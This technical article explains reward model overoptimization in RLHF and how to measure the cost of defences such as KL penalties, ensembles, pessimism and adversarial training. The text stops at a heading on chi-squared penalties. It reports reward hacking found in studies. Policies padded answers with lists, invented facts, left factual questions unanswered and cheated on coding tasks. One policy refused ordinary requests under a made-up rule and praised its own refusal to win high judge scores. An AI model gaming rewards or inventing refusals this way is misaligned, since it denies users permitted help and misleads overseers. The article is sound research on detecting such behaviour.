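# What it costs to harden reward models in RLHF: output quality, preference accuracy and compute

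## How RLHF uses a reward model, and how the policy comes to exploit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to state as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model until it can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would prefer that response. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. They measure how far the policy has drifted by comparing it with the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this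 last step.

RLHF uses a reward model to score responses because having people score them all would be slow and expensive. The reward model only estimates what people want, and the last step of RLHF optimizes the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are trained on human comparisons of outputs. In an early and influential experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons, and labelling the training set took thousands of hours. Even careful people give noisy labels. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test subset, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

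To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the labeller chose, $y_r$ the one that the labeller rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

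$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that computes the score from the internal state at the last token. Lambert notes that developers most often train it for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

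Adding the same constant to the scores of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 5 means nothing by itself. Developers usually report preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. These held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs.

### The objective: reward minus β times KL divergence

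With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from a collection $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, equal to the KL coefficient β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the difference for that response is 4.6 nats.

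*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included the penalty, to stop the policy moving too far from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used it both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model saw in training. Most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026, according to Lambert.

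The objective has an exact solution, which explains a good deal of what goes wrong:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward model's score. One extra point multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The formula doesn't include the response's true quality, so a point given in error counts as much as a point the response deserves.

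### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training of the policy. The system draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. This shifts compute from training to inference, since every answer takes n generations.

Picking the top scorer changes the distribution of outputs, so best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the model it samples. The standard expression for it is

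$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 4.5 for n = 256. It is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, which tends to be true of long free-form answers but not of one-word answers.

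### Why an accurate reward model errs on optimized text

Preference accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts preferences on one distribution of responses, but optimization then moves the policy to a different distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical paper that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that good prediction on the first distribution does not guarantee good prediction on the second.

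*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can give three responses to a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but an irrelevant feature earns it the highest reward. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly. It also orders about 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the model correctly, which would be an excellent preference accuracy. Best-of-n sampling on the same numbers gives the following results.

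| n | Chance of returning the bad response | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |

A little selection helps because it mostly picks the better of the two common responses. More selection finds the rare error and returns it repeatedly. The average reward rises with each row of the table, while true quality peaks and then falls below where it began. This is overoptimization, in which further gains in the reward model's score come with lower true quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse at the same task on new examples. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, but those gains no longer improve true quality.

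Real reward models show the same weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same summary comparisons, varying only the random seeds. At the largest of the three sizes they tried, all 25 were about 71% accurate. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with a different pretraining seed also scored the winning summaries well below the scores given by the model that picked them. Near-ties between good summaries may account for some of the disagreements over winners, but they less easily explain this gap in scores.

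Reward models can make very odd errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, examined three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference accuracy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to responses with no punctuation. A plausible reason is that labellers almost never see such text, so training did not lower its score. These exploits (poor responses that the reward model scores highly) were found through a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary training would run into such errors.

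A policy can learn to exploit a reward model with needless lists during ordinary training. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so the labellers had not particularly favoured them. The reward models still learned to associate lists with better answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, later measured this kind of bias in a reward model of their own. When they deleted headers, bold type and list markers from 18,537 responses but kept every other character, the score fell by almost half a standard deviation.

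### The gold-reward-model experiment

To study overoptimization, researchers need to measure true quality at many levels of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL coefficients and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Measuring quality this way requires a new round of labelling for each level of optimization.

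Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model, and most later work follows their design. It runs as follows:

1. A large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, plays the part of human judgment. This is the gold reward model, and its score counts as true quality by definition.
2. The policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such pairs and held back a tenth for validation.
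3. The researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimize a policy against one proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and record both scores as the KL divergence grows.

The proxy is trained only on the labels, not the gold score, just as an ordinary reward model is trained only on people's choices. In these runs the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so equal KL divergences do not imply equal effects across the two methods.

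In the newest version of the experiment, Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) averaged two gold models of 8 billion parameters each and trained their policies with a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. Gold reward levelled off and barely fell, but by the end of training 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

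The two proxies had the same preference accuracy, 79.8%, but the policies trained against them learned different behaviors. Those trained against the proxy built on Qwen invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% for the two starting models before RLHF. Those trained against the proxy built on Llama left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

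A gold model is also learned, so comparing the proxy with it doesn't reveal mistakes they share. Judges from an unrelated model family agreed with this gold reward on about 86% of pairs. That makes the gold reward good enough for comparing defences, but less reliable for claims about what people would think.

### Four defences, and what they might suppress

Hardening means any change to a reward model, or to how its score is used, that makes it harder to exploit. The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it departs from the reference model, and a larger penalty coefficient β keeps the policy closer to text that the reward model can judge. Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the mean or the minimum, so that an error in one matters less if the others do not share it. Pessimism lowers a response's reward in proportion to how uncertain the reward model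 is about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a version for normally distributed uncertainty in which the reward becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\mu$ is the mean estimate and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. In adversarial training, developers search for exploits, add them to the preference data as rejected responses and retrain the reward model, which should then no longer score those exploits highly.

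All four defences also rely on proxies, since none measures true quality. They respond to distance from the reference model, disagreement, uncertainty or resemblance to a known exploit, and a good response can have any of these properties. A policy that has learned to answer much better than the reference model has necessarily moved away from it. In discussing the KL penalty, Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers want the policy to diverge wherever they can be confident of an improvement. Reward models may also disagree about an unusual but excellent answer, and one trained to penalize lists may give a recipe a lower score. An evaluation of each defence should therefore check what good behaviour it suppresses along with the bad.

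## How to measure what a defence costs

Hardening a reward model can change how good the policy gets, how much optimization it needs to get there, how far quality falls after its peak and how much compute the whole process takes. Papers often merge these effects into one number, such as a win rate at the end of training. A defence can leave one measure unchanged and worsen another, so it helps to keep five measures separate.

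### Five measures of cost

Peak quality is the highest true quality the policy reaches during optimization. A developer gets it only by stopping at that point. Final quality is the true quality when optimization ends, and it matters more to a developer who can't reliably tell when the peak has passed.

Peak quality and final quality can change separately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges, language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that act as reward models by scoring each response from 0 to 9. Among judges that gave a score without reasoning first, larger ones generally delayed overoptimization and raised peak quality, but every policy trained with these judges had overoptimized severely by the end of training. A larger judge therefore seems worth the extra compute if the measure is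 peak quality, but not if it is final quality.

Researchers can compare the quality of policies that have moved equally far from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. This distinguishes a defence that yields higher quality for the same movement from one that only slows the movement, as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' runs. The comparison only works between policies optimized with the same method. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without affecting quality.

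Preference accuracy is easy to measure, but how well it predicts output quality depends on how developers use the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark where they pick the one correct response out of four. The scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The researchers then trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. A defence that lowers accuracy by a few points could therefore hurt a developer who uses best-of-n but make no visible difference to one who uses PPO.

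Compute includes training the reward model, scoring responses while the policy trains, which is easy to overlook, and generating any extra responses at inference. Liu and colleagues trained each policy for about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, while another 32 ran the judges that reason before scoring. Training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware when a judge compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

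A defence can lower the rate of exploits by making the policy worse at everything, so this list leaves that rate out. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how policies cheat, every defence cut the rate of cheating below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task: penalizing detected cheating, and filtering cheating out of the data for the initial fine-tuning.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

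Two short formulas describe how true quality changed with optimization in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward-model experiment:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to data, and this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient that shares its symbol. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of $d$ at the start, and β sets how quickly overoptimization eats into it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

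| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Quality at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

(α/2β is the distance at which the maximum score occurs, although one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum score itself.) The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

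Gao and colleagues suggest that the coefficients α and β reflect different kinds of error. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise. True quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score, and they associate this loss with α. They attribute an actual fall in quality mostly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which they associate with β. If this is right, a defence aimed at unfamiliar text should mainly lower β. If it also makes the reward model less responsive to real differences in quality, it lowers α too.

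Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the curve predicted the new results well. They did not test the reinforcement learning curve this way, and it fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes the slope, but they found that this extrapolated substantially worse.

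Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every reward model size, and only β fell as size increased. Enlarging the reward model is therefore itself a way to harden it, and a natural alternative to any defence that needs extra compute. More preference data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons, and the coefficients did not change with the amount of data in any regular way. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

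### What later work found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a rule for data. In their model, true quality varies normally across responses with standard deviation σ, and the gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL divergence of at most $K$ grows roughly as

$$\sigma\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and provide no information about any others. At best, they identify the best response among those compared, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Past a certain point, moving further from the reference model therefore cannot improve quality. This limit doesn't by itself explain why quality falls, since an ideal reward model in their setup would never make the policy worse.

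The rule that peak quality grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons, was tested on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and peak quality was measured under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact form, although the larger reward models favoured the square root more clearly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. A defence can therefore be judged by how many extra labels would raise peak quality by the same amount, and even a modest rise could be equivalent to a great many labels.

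Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these algorithms on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven KL coefficients, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results don't settle which formula is right. Policies that were allowed to move far from the reference model often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, so a single measurement at the end of the pass would miss their best performance.

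Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting RLHF over a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. They assumed that the coefficients stayed the same from round to round, and they expected the formula to fail when rounds became too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed the direction of the prediction. Overoptimization shrank with each round, though the improvements began to level off after three.

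The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possibilities: quality can only improve, only decline, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They argue that quality under best-of-n can change direction at most once, although a reward model with errors scattered across its range of scores might produce more turns. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case without a fall. A reward model that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks responses correctly, so the error never harms best-of-n. Fitting Gao and colleagues' curve to a new defence is therefore reasonable only after checking that quality rises and then falls in the data.

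### A worked example of the crossover

The numbers in this example are invented. A plain reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.2. Hardening makes it a little less responsive to real quality but much harder to exploit, so the hardened model has α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The best-of-n formula gives these results:

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Approximate n | Plain quality | Hardened quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
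| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 1.7 billion | 0.45 | 2.03 |

Quality peaks at 1.25 with the plain model, at $d$ = 2.5, and at about 2.03 with the hardened model, at $d$ = 4.5. Hardening lowers quality slightly below $d$ = 1, where the curves cross, and raises it by a growing margin above that. A paper that compared the peaks would report a gain of 62%, but a developer who samples four responses per prompt would get slightly worse answers than with the plain model. Nobody could reach the hardened model's peak by best-of-n, because it would take 1.7 billion samples.

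Accounting for compute moves the crossover. Suppose the hardened model is an ensemble of five reward models and scoring takes nearly all the compute. A budget of 20 scores per prompt allows 20 candidates with the plain model, for a quality of 1.02, or 4 with the ensemble, for 0.65. The ensemble catches up only at about 200 scores per prompt, and by 1,400 it is clearly ahead, at 1.47 against 1.25. If generating the responses takes much more compute than scoring them, the crossover moves back towards six candidates.

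### How a comparison can mislead

True quality is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because the judge that measures it may share the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem with the judges that reason before scoring. They trained some of these judges with reinforcement learning alone, and taught others to imitate the reasoning of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, before reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, the judges that imitated first scored 85.9 for agreement with the gold judge and the others scored 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement. Policies trained with the reinforcement-only judges overoptimized in the usual way and earned poor gold scores, while policies trained with the imitating judges earned very high ones.

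The high scores came from an exploit. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, and all of them used the same strategy. The policy refused an ordinary request, such as one for an essay on good habits, cited an invented rule against it, and then added a note praising the refusal. A plausible explanation is that the imitating judges had learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same outputs earned undeserved high scores from both.

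Switching to a different judge did not expose the problem. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers also rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still did not detect it. Any defence tested on these scores alone would have looked successful.

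The gap between the reward model's score and the true score is also an unreliable measure. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so, as Wahi points out, the gap can't be compared across reward models without calibration. Many defences change the scale. Taking the minimum of an ensemble, for example, lowers nearly every score, which shrinks the gap even if the policy's behaviour stays the same.

Papers often stop the baseline at the wrong point, which can make a defence look better than it is. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), plain best-of-n on a set of school mathematics problems got better and then worse as n grew, while a pessimistic version kept improving. Comparing the two at the largest n overstates the benefit of pessimism, because a developer using the plain version could choose a smaller n, which would also save compute. The same problem affects training. *Information-Theoretic Reward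 Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that a plain reward model with well-timed early stopping beat the same model with a KL penalty. A comparison that let the plain run continue to the end could easily have favoured the KL penalty.

The reverse error is to pick each policy's best checkpoint using the same judge and prompts that produce the final result. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, and a developer without access to true quality couldn't have identified that checkpoint.

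A new defence tends to be tuned more carefully than the baseline, and part of its advantage may come from that. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, discuss a regularized form of best-of-n that is better in theory when quality means average true reward. In earlier experiments, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat it, either on quality or on the number of samples needed. Sriraman and Block also prove that well-tuned plain best-of-n is optimal when quality means the win rate against another model, so the choice of quality measure can also change which method is better.

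A single run can also miss an exploit altogether and make a flawed reward model look robust. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge deliberately built to accept every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. A policy seeded with examples of this exploit began to use it at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But an unseeded policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit.

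### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Keep the preference data, starting policy, prompts and base model of the reward model the same, and change only the defence. Add a second baseline that spends the defence's extra compute on something simple, such as a larger reward model.

2. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, on prompts kept apart from the final test. Then lock the choices. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) did this by fixing its choice of metrics before a blind test.

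3. Repeat both reward model training and policy training with at least three seeds, and report the spread. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* crossed four judges with two sets of problems and three seeds, which makes it easier to tell an effect of the judge from an accident of one run.

4. Optimize well past the expected peak and publish the whole curve. Report peak quality, final quality and quality at several shared values of KL divergence, including the light optimization that many developers use. Report quality at a realistic stopping point as well, chosen without looking at the test results.

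5. Measure true quality with a judge that shares neither training data nor model family with the reward model, and state exactly what that judge measures. Have people read a sample of the highest-scoring outputs, since this is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented rules.

6. Test the defence both where an exploit is available and where none is. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) did so for coding tasks and reported the rate of cheating alongside the share of problems solved. Without a defence, the policies cheated in 79% to 100% of cases when they could. When they couldn't, the defences made no measurable difference to coding ability, which is the evidence needed to say that a defence costs little in normal use.

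7. Report preference accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs separately from accuracy on known exploits. List the compute for training the reward model, for scoring during policy training and for inference, because a developer who trains once and serves millions of users will weigh them very differently from one who is running an experiment.

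## Setting the KL penalty

Adding the KL penalty takes fewer resources than adding any of the other three defences. It needs no extra reward model or new preference data, only the reference model's probability for each response the policy generates. The KL coefficient β determines both how strongly the penalty guards against exploits and how much real improvement it blocks.

### From tokens to whole responses

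Language models write one token at a time, and most implementations apply the penalty at each token. At token $t$ it is approximately

$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the same arrangement, so most tokens in its training carry a penalty but no reward.

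The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token penalties add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole response. If the policy makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the reference model does, the log-ratio is about 9.8 nats, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is about one point of reward. A token that the policy makes less likely adds a small bonus to the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative.

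Some recipes subtract the KL penalty from the training objective rather than from the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

### The best policy for a given β

The exact solution given earlier takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses, and define

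$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving this for $r_\theta$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

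Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points above the others, which all score the same. The table shows how often the best policy writes that response for two starting probabilities.

| β | Multiplier $e^{2/\beta}$ | Share if it started at 1% | Share if it started at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
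| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

As β falls from 1 to 0.2, the 1% response goes from uncommon to nearly the only thing the policy writes. A response with reference probability $p$ makes up half of the policy's output once its lead in reward reaches $\beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$. At β = 0.2, the one-in-a-million response would need a lead of about 2.8 points to reach that share.

With β = 1, the policy avoids the response with the 2-point lead 93% of the time, whether that response is an exploit or an excellent answer. This helps if the lead is a reward model error and hurts if the lead is deserved. The penalty therefore suppresses exploits more than good answers only if exploits are rarer under the reference model or have smaller leads, and neither condition is guaranteed.

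In the formula, only the ratio $r_\theta/\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Because reward models have no common scale, a value of β from one paper means little in another. Instead of fixing β, some developers choose a target KL divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

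Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in their gold-reward-model experiment, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The coefficient did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A larger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs.

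If this holds generally, the penalty cannot raise peak quality. It can keep final quality high, but only if β stops the policy near the peak. One reinforcement learning curve from the last section peaks at 1.79, at a distance of 4.5. On that curve, a penalty that stops the policy at a distance of 2 gives a quality of 1.45, and one that stops it at 8 gives 1.35. Developers who can measure true quality during training could get 1.79 by saving checkpoints and picking the best.

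Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default settings. Even without a KL penalty, their training algorithm, PPO, slowed the policy's drift from its starting point by discouraging large steps away from a recent version of the policy. They didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

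Later evidence is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* found that early stopping beat a KL penalty, which fits the original result. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried several KL coefficients in a similar experiment and found that the penalty kept the gold reward rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point.

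*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that how developers apply the penalty matters. In its experiments, periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy (a reference reset) worked better than a fixed β, including a weaker one.

In theory, resetting the reference model only loosens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum each time, five rounds at β = 1 multiply the odds of the response in the example by 7.4 five times, the same as one round at β = 0.2. The experiments therefore included a schedule that kept the original reference model and divided β by the round number, giving both methods the same optimum in every round. The schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not match the resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had proved good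 in the previous round. Since both methods had the same optimum, the resets' advantage over the schedule must have come from the path that training took, which an explanation based only on early stopping leaves out.

### When errors have heavy tails

A small KL divergence can still permit a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true utility plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

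When rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the total probability of all responses scoring above a high threshold $t$ to about $c/t$. Those responses score at least $t$, so the average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is about $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. This product shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

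For instance, suppose the chance that a response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If scores instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

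A policy can earn a high reward yet be no more useful than the reference model if its extreme scores come from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. A looser penalty is then better in the long run, and a tight one mainly reduces output quality.

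Independence, however, requires more than an error that averages zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error meets that condition and is normally distributed, but is present only for responses within one standard deviation of average utility. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these responses, because only they can have large errors. Expected utility therefore stays within that range, however strongly one selects on the score.

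They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat generated. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Random samples provide little information about the far tail of the reward distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. That gain is far too small for the exploit to matter under a KL penalty.

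These tests are reassuring, but they covered only two fairly small models, measured scores rather than errors, and searched a tiny part of the possible text. Light tails also don't rule out ordinary overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues had observed. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because errors and utility are not independent. The list-writing assistant described earlier fits this explanation, since lists are common enough that a policy can adopt them with little increase in KL divergence.

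Limiting the range of the reward prevents the catastrophic case, but it is a drawback when real differences in value are also extreme. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if developers clipped its rewards.

### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

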